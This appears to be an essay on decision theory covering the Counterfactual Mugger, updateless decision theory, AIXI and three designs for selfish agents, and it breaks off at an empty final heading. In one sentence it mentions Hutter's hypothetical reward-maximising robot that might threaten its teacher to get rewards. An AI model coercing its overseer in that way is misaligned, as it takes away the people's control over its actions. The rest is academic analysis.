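# Selfish agents, the Counterfactual Mugger and reflective consistency

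## The Counterfactual Mugger

The Counterfactual Mugger is a thought experiment in decision theory. An agent loses a coin toss, and a being that reliably predicts behaviour asks it for $100. If the agent had won, the being would have given it $10,000, but only if the agent would pay after losing. Paying now gains the agent nothing, but an agent that would refuse could never have won the $10,000.

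In 2009 Wei Dai proposed a decision theory under which agents pay the counterfactual mugger. In 2011 he observed that two natural designs for a selfish agent refuse to pay, and that both would rewrite themselves if they expected such cases. We need the exact problem to judge whether that is a fault, and whether the fault lies in selfishness or in how the agents use evidence.

### Nesov's problem

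Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Omega, the honest superhuman predictor found in many such puzzles, comes to you and says that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. It adds that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have handed over the $100 after tails. Omega can work out what you would do after tails even if the coin comes up heads.

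Nesov rules out the easy ways to avoid the problem. Omega tells the truth about the toss and about what it would have done. Your answer affects nothing else in the world. You will never meet Omega again, so you have no reputation with it to build. You had not heard of the game before the coin fell, so you could not have committed yourself in advance, for instance by signing a contract under which refusing Omega costs you $1,000. A postscript deals with the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, on which different outcomes of a chance event each happen in some branch of reality. Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in almost all branches, so almost no other version of you is collecting the $10,000.

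If the coin is deterministic, "fair" can only describe what you knew about it. Omega may have known more, and one participant in the discussion noted that Omega could even be reporting a toss that won't happen for a thousand years. Another reader added that the stated odds hold only if Omega's knowledge of the coin did not affect its decision to make the offer. If Omega makes the offer only when it foresees tails, people who pay lose their money and have no chance of the prize.

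One reader proposed an everyday version. A lottery van comes to your street with two tickets left, one of them worth $10,000. You are out, so a friend next door buys you a ticket for $100, picks the wrong one, and would like the $100 back. Two people answered that you owe it. Others pointed out two differences from the Counterfactual Mugger. You will go on living next to your friend, but you have no such relationship with Omega. Also, Omega would have paid you only if you were the sort of person who pays after losing, and the lottery example doesn't say that your friend would have kept the winnings if you were the sort to refuse repayment.

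### The arithmetic

Seen from before the toss, there are two ways to be.

| | After heads | After tails | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once the coin has landed tails, only the tails column is left, and it favours refusing, which yields $0 rather than −$100. Everyone in the debate accepts both calculations, but they disagree about which one should guide someone already standing in front of Omega. In a later, symmetric variant, Omega asks for money whichever way the coin lands.

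The exact sums matter little. If the prize is G, the cost is C and the chance of heads is p, a disposition to pay has an expected value of pG − (1−p)C, and a disposition to refuse has an expected value of zero. The disposition to pay is therefore better whenever pG is greater than (1−p)C. With a prize of $10,000 and a cost of $100, this is true for any chance of heads above 1 in 101.

The inequality also clarifies an argument from the original discussion. One reader defended paying by imagining that Omega tells you that you just missed $10,000 because it predicted you would refuse. You would surely wish you were a payer. A second reader swapped the sums, so that Omega asks for $10,000 after tails and offers only $100 after heads. On hearing that you had missed the $100, you would still wish you were a payer, yet at even odds the deal is terrible (an expected gain of $50 against an expected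 loss of $5,000). The first reader answered that it depends on the frequencies. If Omega asks for the $10,000 once in a billion times and otherwise hands payers $100, the expected cost of being a payer is a thousandth of a cent. Regret at missing a prize is therefore not a reason to pay unless you also know the odds.

Nor does Omega have to be infallible. Suppose its prediction is right with probability r, for payers and refusers alike. After heads a payer now gets the prize with probability r, and a refuser gets it by mistake with probability 1−r. The gain from being a payer shrinks to the difference between the two, and the condition becomes

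p(2r − 1)G > (1 − p)C.

At the standard stakes, this holds for any r above 0.505. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, payers gain $2,950 on average and refusers gain $2,000. One comment on the post made the same point without algebra, saying that the predictor only has to be accurate enough for the payoffs to favour paying. The problem therefore remains even if a perfect predictor is impossible.

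### Two rules for choosing

Explaining how the two calculations differ requires a few terms. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard, and for now we can measure it in dollars. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before the observations in question. After an observation, the agent can condition on it by eliminating the possibilities that the observation excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. If an agent conditions on tails, its probability for heads drops from 0.5 to 0. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make.

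E[U | X] denotes expected utility given X. An agent that has observed o can follow either of two rules.

- **Updateful rule:** choose the action a with the highest E[U | a, o].
- **Updateless rule:** choose the policy π with the highest E[U | π], reckoned by the prior, and then do π(o), the action which that policy assigns to o.

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the updateless rule as a calculation that the agent could finish before it observes anything. For each possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent adds up the utility of every possible history of the world, weighted by the history's probability if the agent implements f. It then chooses the mapping with the highest total, f*. When it receives an input X, it returns f*(X) without calculating any more expected utilities.

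When Omega asks for the money, an updateful agent compares E[U | pay, tails] = −100 with E[U | refuse, tails] = 0 and refuses. An updateless agent compares the expected utilities of whole policies, which are 4,950 for paying after tails and 0 for refusing, so it chooses the first policy and pays. It still knows that the coin landed tails, and it uses that knowledge to look up what its policy prescribes, but not to change the weights it gave heads and tails when choosing the policy.

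In ordinary life the two rules nearly always agree. They differ when something in the world depends on what the agent would do under an observation that it does not make. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that choosing by policy does better in such cases, because an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, but not vice versa. This is right if "better" means better in expectation under the prior. If the coin lands tails, though, the payer is $100 poorer than the refuser. Soares and Fallenstein also trace the idea back further than the forum posts suggest, noting that the philosopher David Gauthier advocated choosing by policy in 1994 and that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied it to an infinite decision problem in 2004.

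The rules can also disagree without a superhuman benefactor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to the mugging. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob knows how Alice thinks, but he cannot see her face. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and is known to hide every card, p is one half and she loses 25 cents. Showing a low card therefore looks better by 25 cents. But if she always shows her low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a full dollar whenever she draws a high one. Her expected loss is then 50 cents a game, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card. Hiding a low card costs her 25 cents in that game, but the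 same policy saves her 75 cents when she draws a high card. Omega offers the same kind of trade at higher stakes, and anybody who plays against a shrewd opponent faces something like it.

### How the standard theories answer

The two leading decision theories both condition on what the agent has observed, o. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes causal decision theory as maximising E[U | do(d), o], where do(d) means that an outside intervention sets the decision to d. Evidential decision theory maximises E[U | d, o], which treats the decision as evidence. After tails, a causal agent refuses to pay Omega because handing over $100 would cause only the loss of $100. An evidential agent grants that paying is excellent evidence about what Omega predicted, but it also refuses, because once the coin has landed tails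 that prediction no longer affects how much money the agent gets.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory to repair causal decision theory in cases where somebody predicts the agent. Under it, the agent reasons as though its choice also determines what a good predictor of that choice will conclude. This is enough for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a closed box with money only if it foresaw that the agent would leave a second, smaller sum alone, but not for the Counterfactual Mugger. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) lists the mugging among the problems Yudkowsky could not solve, in a version with $1,000 and $1,000,000 and the sides of the coin swapped. (He first credited the puzzle to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, then corrected himself, saying that Nesov had invented it independently and that Drescher's case was a related one with a transparent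 box.) Yudkowsky had no doubt that the agent should pay, and called that the only reflectively consistent answer, meaning one that an agent would not want to rewrite itself to avoid. But he lacked a general procedure that produces this answer, because by the time Omega asks for the money, the agent already knows that it cannot get the million.

Timeless decision theory recommends refusing less clearly than the other two do. *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (2010) asked the question directly, and one answer was that the theory is underspecified. Nesov reportedly held that it can be set up by hand to recommend paying, and others doubted this. If a theory recommends paying only after its user has written the desired dependence into the model, then it arguably does not recommend paying by itself.

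Updateless decision theory (UDT) came a few weeks after Yudkowsky's list. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that receives an input and must return an output. The algorithm has preferences about how certain programs run, and the world is one such program, which contains the algorithm. Dai wrote the mugging as a few lines of code, again with the coin's sides swapped. The agent starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with nothing on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way, so paying is better by the familiar $4,950 on average. The algorithm never sets the probability of the lost branch to zero. Dai adds that choosing to pay must make it sufficiently more likely that Omega predicts payment. At these stakes the required margin is one percentage point,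 which is equivalent to the 0.505 threshold.

Dai's first version used the prior to choose single actions, and he later replaced it with one that chooses whole policies. *Updateless Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, illustrates the reason with an example. Somebody flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. An agent that picks one action at a time may take the $10 if it expects its counterpart who sees the other side to do the same. An agent that picks a policy takes the $20 whichever side it sees. The two versions agree in the mugging because only one observation there calls for a decision.

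Causal and evidential agents would both have agreed to pay if someone had asked them early enough. According to abramdemski and JoshuaFox, an evidential agent agrees at any time before it learns how the coin fell, while a causal agent agrees only before Omega has examined the agent, because no later choice can cause a different prediction. An evidential agent would therefore still pay if it ignored the result of the toss, but a causal agent would also have to treat Omega's prediction as something that depends on its policy.

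### No-mega

Another predictor could reward people who would refuse to pay Omega. Caspian, a commenter on Nesov's post, raised this possibility with a being named No-mega, which is just as trustworthy as Omega. Without asking you anything, No-mega works out what you would have done if Omega had asked you for $100 and you had never met No-mega. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

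Caspian then imagined a magic box. With probability q No-mega comes out of it, and otherwise Omega does and plays the usual game. Before the box opens, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1−q) × 4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth q × 10,000. Paying is the better policy only when

q < 4,950 / 14,950 ≈ 0.331.

Another commenter used the same method and got 9/29, about 0.310. That comment sets the prize at 10 and the cost at 1, so paying is more expensive relative to the prize. As the cost approaches zero, the threshold rises only to one third, because No-mega pays refusers every time and Omega pays only on heads.

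Yudkowsky replied that he would have no reason to think about No-mega unless he knew of it, so he would collect its money only if it asked what he would do with that knowledge. Someone else argued that once Omega appears, Omega is nearly certain to exist and No-mega is still a fantasy, so one can ignore No-mega. That argument is sound for an updateful agent, though such an agent refuses Omega anyway. Another commenter noticed that an updateless agent cannot argue that way, since it would be using the meeting with Omega to reweigh the policies. If its prior gave No-mega a chance of one half, it should refuse Omega even after meeting it.

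Paying is still the better policy in the ordinary case because of how Omega's prior probability compares with that of rival predictors. Even if Omega's prior probability is only one in a trillion, the paying policy has an advantage of $4,950 divided by a trillion, which is tiny but above zero, and it costs nothing in worlds where Omega never appears. Only rival predictors can make refusing the better policy, and they have rivals too. According to one of the replies, there is no reason to think that a reversed No-mega, which rewards those who would pay, is any less likely than the original. If the two are equally likely, their rewards cancel and Omega's offer makes paying the better policy. In the problem as Nesov states it, No-mega does not appear and the updateless agent pays. Outside that problem, the agent pays because its prior gives payers a higher expected reward than refusers, and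 an agent with a different prior could follow the same rule and refuse.

### An earlier version

Nesov was not the first to think of a case like this. A comment under his post points to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about Josh Von Korff, then a graduate student in physics at Berkeley. Von Korff wanted a decision rule that gets Newcomb's problem right. His rule was to plan all your future decisions to maximise your current expected utility, and then stick to the plan. This is very nearly the updateless rule, and it came two years before Dai's post.

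Von Korff's example is set in ancient Greece. Each day on the road, a traveller meets either a beggar or a god. The traveller can give the beggar a penny. The god gives a gold coin, but only to a traveller who would have given the penny if he had met a beggar instead. If both kinds of meeting are reasonably common, giving has the highest expected payoff. Because the meetings recur, a traveller who gives today may well meet a god tomorrow, and can think of the pennies as a running cost. This makes giving easier to accept than in Nesov's example, which has only one encounter. Easwaran still found the advice odd. A traveller who has met a beggar and cares only about himself seems to have no reason to part with the penny. By Easwaran's account, he gives it up in the actual world so that his closest counterpart, who meets a god, will receive the gold.

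## Three ways to build a selfish agent

Easwaran's traveller cares only about himself, but that preference is hard to specify in a utility function. Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, assumed that evolution made people at least partly selfish and asked how a programmer would build the same trait into an agent. The post lists three designs, which differ in what the utility function takes as its input, whether it ever changes, and how it picks out the person who counts as "me".

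### The designs

Suppose two strangers, Ada and Ben, wake up in separate rooms that look alike from inside. Somebody is about to give one of them $100. Ada is selfish, and we can count her utility in dollars.

If Ada has perception-based utility, her utility function takes her own stream of observations or rewards as its input. Seeing $100 arrive is worth 100 to her, and an outcome in which Ben gets the money is worth 0, because she sees nothing arrive. The function never changes, and it mentions neither Ada nor Ben. It serves Ada because it runs in her head on signals from her eyes, and an exact copy in Ben's head would serve Ben. Because only the signal counts, a forged $100 that she never detects is worth 100, and a real $100 in an account she never hears of is worth nothing. One commenter on Dai's post doubted that people's desires work like this. The commenter claimed to be able to care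 about the number of ducks actually in a childhood pond rather than the number that seemed to be there, "or I would just drug myself".

A fixed world-based utility function takes a whole possible world as its input, including facts that nobody observes. To make it selfish, the designer includes a description detailed enough to single out one person, and the function never changes after that. If the description fits Ada, a world in which she gets $100 is worth 100 whether or not she finds out. If Ben had the same function, he would value only Ada's money and would act to get her more of it.

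Observation-revised utility also takes whole worlds as input, but it changes. Dai describes a variant of UDT that begins by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same one. When Ada wakes up, $100 for Ben is worth as much to her as $100 for herself. Then she reads the number 1 on the inside of her door. Ben's door says 2, so he drops out, and from then on only her own money counts. If both doors had said 1, she would still care about them both. One way to write this is

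Uₒ(w) = the total money that goes, in world w, to people who have observed o.

As o grows, the set of people who have observed all of it can only shrink. "Me" is whoever remains.

| Ada's utility function | Ada gets $100 and sees it | Ada gets $100 and never hears of it | Ben gets $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed world-based, with a description of Ada | 100 | 100 | 0 |
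| Observation-revised, before she reads the door | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Observation-revised, after she reads the door | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Once Ada has read her door, the observation-revised function agrees with the fixed one about all three outcomes. The two can still disagree about an Ada who would have read a different number. A description of Ada can cover her in every possible world, but an Ada who saw a 2 has not made the real Ada's observation. The Counterfactual Mugger exploits this difference.

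Another commenter suggested treating the change as learning. On this view, Ada has one constant goal, labelled "selfishness", but is unsure whose welfare the label refers to. When she wakes up, she gives Ben and herself a probability of one half each, so $100 for either is worth 50. She then learns which of them it is from the number on the door. The commenter thought this turned the observation-revised design back into the fixed one. It does rank the outcomes in the table as before. But the goal is constant only if the label already refers to one of the two people before Ada looks at the door. Which of them it refers to depends on who she is, and a function of whole worlds doesn't take that information as an input.

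### AIXI

Dai's model of perception-based utility is AIXI, an idealised reward-maximising agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the definition in one line. The agent lives through a series of cycles. In each cycle it acts, and its environment then returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. In cycle k it chooses the action

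aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum covers every program q for which T(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The braces show what each sum or maximum ranges over, and "arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum. The other symbols are as follows.

- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, the observation and the reward in cycle k.
- m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
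- q is a program that might be generating everything the agent observes, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- T is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. T(q, a₁…aₘ) is the output of q when the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₘ. (Hutter writes U for the machine, which would be easy to confuse with utility.)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all the programs that would produce a given history of observations and rewards, and weights each by 2^(−ℓ(q)), so every extra bit halves a program's weight. These weights are the agent's prior, which makes simple worlds more probable than complicated ones. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might send and take the best action in each later cycle. They are in chronological order because the agent will know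 more when it makes its later choices.

AIXI learns by elimination, since a program that contradicts the history so far contributes nothing to the sum. Suppose Ada is such an agent and only two programs still fit what she has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 11. Pulling a lever brings a reward of 100 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/2048, so the shorter program is twice as probable and the expected reward for pulling is about 67. If Ada pulls the lever and gets nothing, only the longer program remains, and the expected reward for trying again is zero.

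*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as planning with a posterior belief, meaning probabilities that the agent revises as observations come in. AIXI therefore follows the updateful rule. The paper also states that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected total reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programs can approximate its choices more and more closely.

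The formula has no term for anyone else's welfare. If Ada is AIXI, Ben's money matters to her only as evidence about her own future rewards. She maximises the rewards she receives and doesn't need to know which person in the world she is. One of Dai's commenters pointed out that AIXI considers only computable worlds and is itself uncomputable, so none of the worlds it considers can contain it.

Whether such an agent acts selfishly depends on what triggers the reward. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain, whose reward combines its own "well-being", such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from a teacher. If the teacher rewarded Ada every time Ben received money, she would work hard for Ben, or she might threaten the teacher, which Hutter also lists as a possibility. Hutter leaves open whether pure reward-maximisers would be egoists or friends. In Dai's classification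 AIXI is selfish either way, because it would help Ben only to get its own rewards.

A perception-based agent doesn't need a reward signal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines utility over the agent's history, which is the record of its actions and perceptions. Maximising reward is one special case. Another is a knowledge-seeking agent, which values an event more the less probable it thought the event was. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function over such histories (roughly, one for which the very distant future makes little difference).

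This extension raises the question of how to value a history that stops. Some of the programs in AIXI's prior produce only a finite output, and one can read this as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. The risky action gives 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that everything ends first. If rewards in cycle t are multiplied by 2^(−t), always choosing the safe action has an expected value of 1, and always choosing the risky one has an expected value of 2/3. The agent avoids risk here only because death cuts off its own rewards. Suppose Ada could buy life insurance that pays Ben after she dies. Her utility function could assign value to buying the policy, since her history includes her actions, but not to Ben's getting the money, because that happens after her history ends.

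### Values that need the word "I"

Under perception-based utility, Ada and Ben can run the same program in the same world and still want different things. The same is true under observation-revised utility once they have read their doors. Such values are indexical, meaning we can state them only with words such as "I", "here" or "now". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs*, what these words refer to varies with the context of use.

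The standard illustration comes from the philosopher John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief that John Perry is making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry".

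A longer description doesn't remove the problem. Perry tries "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi", but he would still have to believe that he was that philosopher. He might also have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket. The description would then not fit him, though he would still be making a mess. A fixed world-based agent faces both difficulties. It has to work out that the person in its description is the one whose actions it controls, and if the description is slightly wrong, it will spend its life enriching someone else.

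Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, takes the point further with two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither can work out from these facts which god he is. Suppose Ada and Ben know that the person in Room 1 will get the $100, but haven't seen their door numbers. If Ada has perception-based utility, she hopes she is in Room 1. If she has a fixed world-based function, she has nothing to hope for, because she already knows what the world contains and therefore its utility.

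Lewis concluded that the object of a belief or desire is a property that people ascribe to themselves, such as being in Room 1, rather than a set of possible worlds. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that this misrepresents many desires, because people also rank outcomes in which they do not exist. For example, a parent may want a child to be safe even if the parent dies. Such desires count against perception-based utility as a complete account of what people want, but they are compatible with Dai's weaker claim that human values seem partly selfish.

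Some philosophers doubt that indexical attitudes are special. María de Ponte describes a dispute between Perry and two of them, Cappelen and Dever, who deny that any attitude is irreducibly about oneself. They are disputing how to describe beliefs and explain actions. Even if they are right, two agents with the same perception-based program will still compete for the $100, and Dai's argument depends only on that competition.

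UDT rules out such competition. McAllister writes its utility function as U: E → ℝ, where E contains every combination of histories that the world's programs might produce and ℝ is the real numbers. The agent's input (its memories and sensory data) helps determine its action but is not an argument of U. A UDT agent can therefore value Ada's money above Ben's, or one copy of Ada above another, as long as it always does so, but it cannot value someone's money because it turns out to be that person.

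Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, says that UDT "solves" the problem of indexical values only by assuming that the agent has none, although people seem to have them. A reply to that post compares the disagreement between copies to hyperbolic discounting, in which a person plans to save money tomorrow but prefers to spend it when tomorrow comes. The reply grants that both may describe human psychology accurately, but holds that a rational agent would negotiate with itself until the conflict was gone.

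### Dai's claim

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai says that agents with perception-based or observation-revised utility are not reflectively consistent (they would want to rewrite themselves), because they refuse to pay the Counterfactual Mugger. Dai's objection to fixed world-based utility is instead that it does not apply to humans, since nobody is born with a detailed self-description in the brain.

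People may still be selfish. Dai thinks they may have perception-based or observation-revised utility, or may have started out that way and since turned themselves into agents with fixed world-based utility. The objection about newborns therefore counts against fixed world-based utility only as the origin of selfishness. An adult has had years to learn who he or she is, and could by now value a particular, well-described person. Dai leaves open whether an agent that rewrites itself should freeze its present values or go back to earlier ones.

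Several commenters thought the origin of selfishness was easy to explain. One wrote that you are connected only to your own nervous system, so you feel only your own pleasures and pains and tend to care only about those. Dai agreed that this was an explanation, but said it was the perception-based design, with all its problems. Another commenter, citing developmental psychology, wrote that an infant first forms the concept of a person, then learns concern for itself and for others at different rates, depending on how strongly other people's emotions affect it. Either account may be true, but neither addresses Dai's question of whether an agent with such values would choose to keep them.

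### Pointing at oneself

Nesov, who had posed the Counterfactual Mugger, objected that Dai seemed to be using "selfish" to mean "not updateless" or "not caring about counterfactuals". Nesov said selfishness usually means concern for a particular individual's welfare, including the welfare of versions of that individual in situations that never happened. A reflectively consistent agent with a world-based utility function can have this concern, even for an individual other than itself.

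Dai replied that "selfish" meant the way each human apparently cares more about himself than about others, and that failing to be updateless was a proposed explanation of this, not its definition. Asked to be more precise, Dai said it meant caring about a particular individual who happens to be oneself, not just any particular individual. This answers the charge that Dai had made selfish agents refuse by definition. Nesov's constructive point still holds, because an agent can pursue one person's interests above all others and still be reflectively consistent.

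It is harder to say whether we should call that agent selfish. One commenter asked about an agent that the favoured person carries in a backpack, or one that works for that person over the internet. If a machine in Ada's backpack ran a fixed world-based function that favours Ada, we would call the machine loyal, but we would call Ada selfish if the same function ran in her head. "Who happens to be myself" is a fact about where the function runs, so the function alone does not determine whether the agent is loyal or selfish.

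Nesov also answered the objection about newborns. A brain doesn't need a description of its owner if it can point at the owner, which it can do because the two are in the same place. Nesov compared this to a file offset, the number that marks where some data begins in a computer's storage. The number still works if the whole computer is moved, but on a computer with different files it leads to different data. Similarly, a gene could build the instruction "look after the person this brain sits in" into every newborn without containing any information about that particular child. The details can come later, from memory or from watching oneself act.

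I think this reply defeats Dai's objection as stated, because people might be able to favour a fixed individual even without an innate description.

 It leaves open what happens when the same instruction points at more than one person.

In Dai's example, a perception-based egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, since both copies will be its future selves. Afterwards, the copy takes the one unit for itself.

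A pointer can lead to either choice, depending on when the agent follows it. If the agent follows it once, before the copying, and from then on values everyone who continues the person it found, the copy that chooses gives the two units away. If each copy follows the pointer again, each finds itself, and the copy that chooses keeps the one unit. A file offset works in the second way, because the same number on a second computer leads to that computer's data. A designer who wants Nesov's reflectively consistent agent must therefore make it follow the pointer once and keep the target.

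## Why two of the three designs refuse to pay

Dai's argument depends on two agents refusing to pay, and their calculations are almost the same. The agent with perception-based utility ignores the $10,000 because it has concluded that the coin did not land heads. The agent with observation-revised utility still gives heads a probability of one half, but it no longer cares what happens if the coin landed heads.

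### A reward-maximiser with two hypotheses

Dai uses AIXI as a model of perception-based utility, but it weighs far too many programs to follow by hand. In the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai therefore proposed a version with only two possible environments. Omega's coin lands heads in one and tails in the other, and the agent starts by giving each a probability of one half.

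Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the rule for valuing a policy p part of the way through the agent's life. Keep only the environments q that would have produced the history so far, and average the future rewards that p would earn in them, weighted by the prior μ:

V(p | history) = Σ{q} μ(q) V(p, q) / Σ{q} μ(q),

where both sums cover only the environments that fit the history. Suppose Ada is this agent. When Omega tells her that the coin landed tails, the heads environment no longer fits, and one term remains in each sum.

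- Pay: 0.5 × (−100) / 0.5 = −100
- Refuse: 0.5 × 0 / 0.5 = 0

Ada refuses. The prize appears in neither line, so she would also refuse if Omega had offered a billion dollars.

### What AIXI cannot express

One commenter suspected that AIXI cannot commit to paying because it recomputes its choice in every cycle. Hutter's results count against this explanation, because he shows that an agent with a fixed lifespan takes the same actions whether it chooses a whole policy at the start or chooses afresh in each cycle. That is surprising, because in the Counterfactual Mugger a choice made before the toss should differ from one made after tails.

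The difference disappears because Hutter's definition of an environment excludes Omega's payment rule. In each cycle, the environment's response can depend only on what has happened so far and the action the agent has just taken. Omega's payment after heads depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed tails.

A heads environment of Hutter's kind must therefore give Ada a fixed sum R, which can be $10,000 or nothing but does not depend on what she would have done after tails. Before the toss, paying is then worth 0.5R − 50 and refusing is worth 0.5R, so she already prefers to refuse.

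| How Ada models the prize after heads | Advantage of paying, before the toss | Advantage of paying, after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, whatever she would do after tails | −$50 | −$100 |
| Dependent on what she would do after tails | +$4,950 | −$100 |

Nesov objected to Dai's derivation on related grounds. AIXI has a probability distribution over programs and sequences of observations, but no separate way to describe a world and its properties. Most thought experiments stipulate that the agent understands the problem, but AIXI would have to learn it from observations, and it is unclear which observations would convey it. Seeing a coin land tails is not by itself a reason to hand over $100. Many programs are compatible with tails, and AIXI's response depends on how much weight each one has. Nesov thought that the programs that model the problem properly might even imply paying.

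That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with Nesov's own problem, in which paying costs $100 and affects nothing else. If AIXI has learned this from its observations, it puts almost all its remaining weight on programs in which paying lowers its rewards by 100, so it refuses, even though it cannot represent Omega's conditional promise about heads. It would pay only if it gave enough weight to programs in which a later reward follows the payment, but then it would not believe it was in Nesov's problem.

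Other formalisms can represent the promise. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that receive the agent's program as input and can run fresh copies of it to find out what the agent would do in situations that have not arisen. Omega is easy to write as such an environment. It tosses a coin, and after tails it asks the agent for $100. After heads it starts a copy, tells the copy that the coin landed tails, asks it for $100, and pays the original agent $10,000 if the copy hands the money over. Omega also fits a narrower class that the paper mentions, due to Bell and colleagues, in which the outputs may depend on what the agent would do in histories that differ from the real one only in the latest observation, as the heads and tails histories do. If Ada has this Omega among her hypotheses, she is in the second row of the table.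 She still refuses once she has conditioned on tails, setting aside the chance that she is herself the copy.

A different way of updating can reverse the refusal. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision framework for agents whose hypotheses are too simple to describe the whole world. Like ordinary conditioning, its update narrows the agent's attention to the branch it has observed. However, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) explains that the update adds the expected return of the discarded branches to a running total instead of deleting it. When we apply this update to each of Ada's policies, paying scores 4,950, which is −50 from the tails branch plus 5,000 carried over from heads. Refusing scores zero, so she pays.

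The update also has a rescaling step, which must treat both policies alike. If Ada reset the running total to zero for each policy separately, she would again be comparing −100 with 0. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop the framework, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it solves both counterfactual mugging and Newcomb's problem. Aryal and colleagues built a small agent that chose correctly in Newcomb's problem, but they did not report testing it on the mugging.

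### An agent that cannot find itself

The earlier objection that none of the worlds AIXI considers can contain AIXI goes further than Nesov's. The commenter who raised it credited the details to Daniel Dewey, who had presented them at an internal meeting of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. If Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of AIXI, AIXI can model that copy only as a program. No program can do everything AIXI does, so every model is wrong. The commenter added that computable approximations of AIXI have a similar problem, because they would have to be exponentially larger than themselves to model themselves properly.

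Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic because they stand outside the environment and seem to be made of something more powerful than it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues that if AIXI's environment might contain another AIXI, AIXI's hypotheses may not include the true environment, and guarantees that depend on its inclusion no longer apply.

Nesov replied that AIXI's programs need not model how AIXI works. A toy world can contain actions that AIXI determines, even though it cannot contain AIXI itself. Omega needs to know only whether the agent would pay after tails. A program can include "would pay" as a constant and still be computable, even though it could not have derived that constant from AIXI's definition. AIXI can therefore consider one world in which Omega foresaw payment and another in which it foresaw refusal. But AIXI cannot regard its present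 choice as deciding between them, which puts it back in the first row of the table.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) discusses a repair to AIXI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave AIXI and its environments access to a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about machines which may themselves consult the device. The resulting agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include agents like itself. But it still conditions on its history, so it rules out the heads branch once it has seen tails.

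Dai is therefore right about the refusal. AIXI refuses to pay, as does any perception-based agent that accepts Nesov's terms and updates on tails in the ordinary way. Dai also claims that such an agent would want to rewrite itself. This is not true of AIXI as Hutter defined it, which is in the first row of the table and prefers refusing both before and after the toss. The claim requires an agent in the second row, whose hypotheses let the prize depend on what the agent would do after tails.

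### The agent that stops caring

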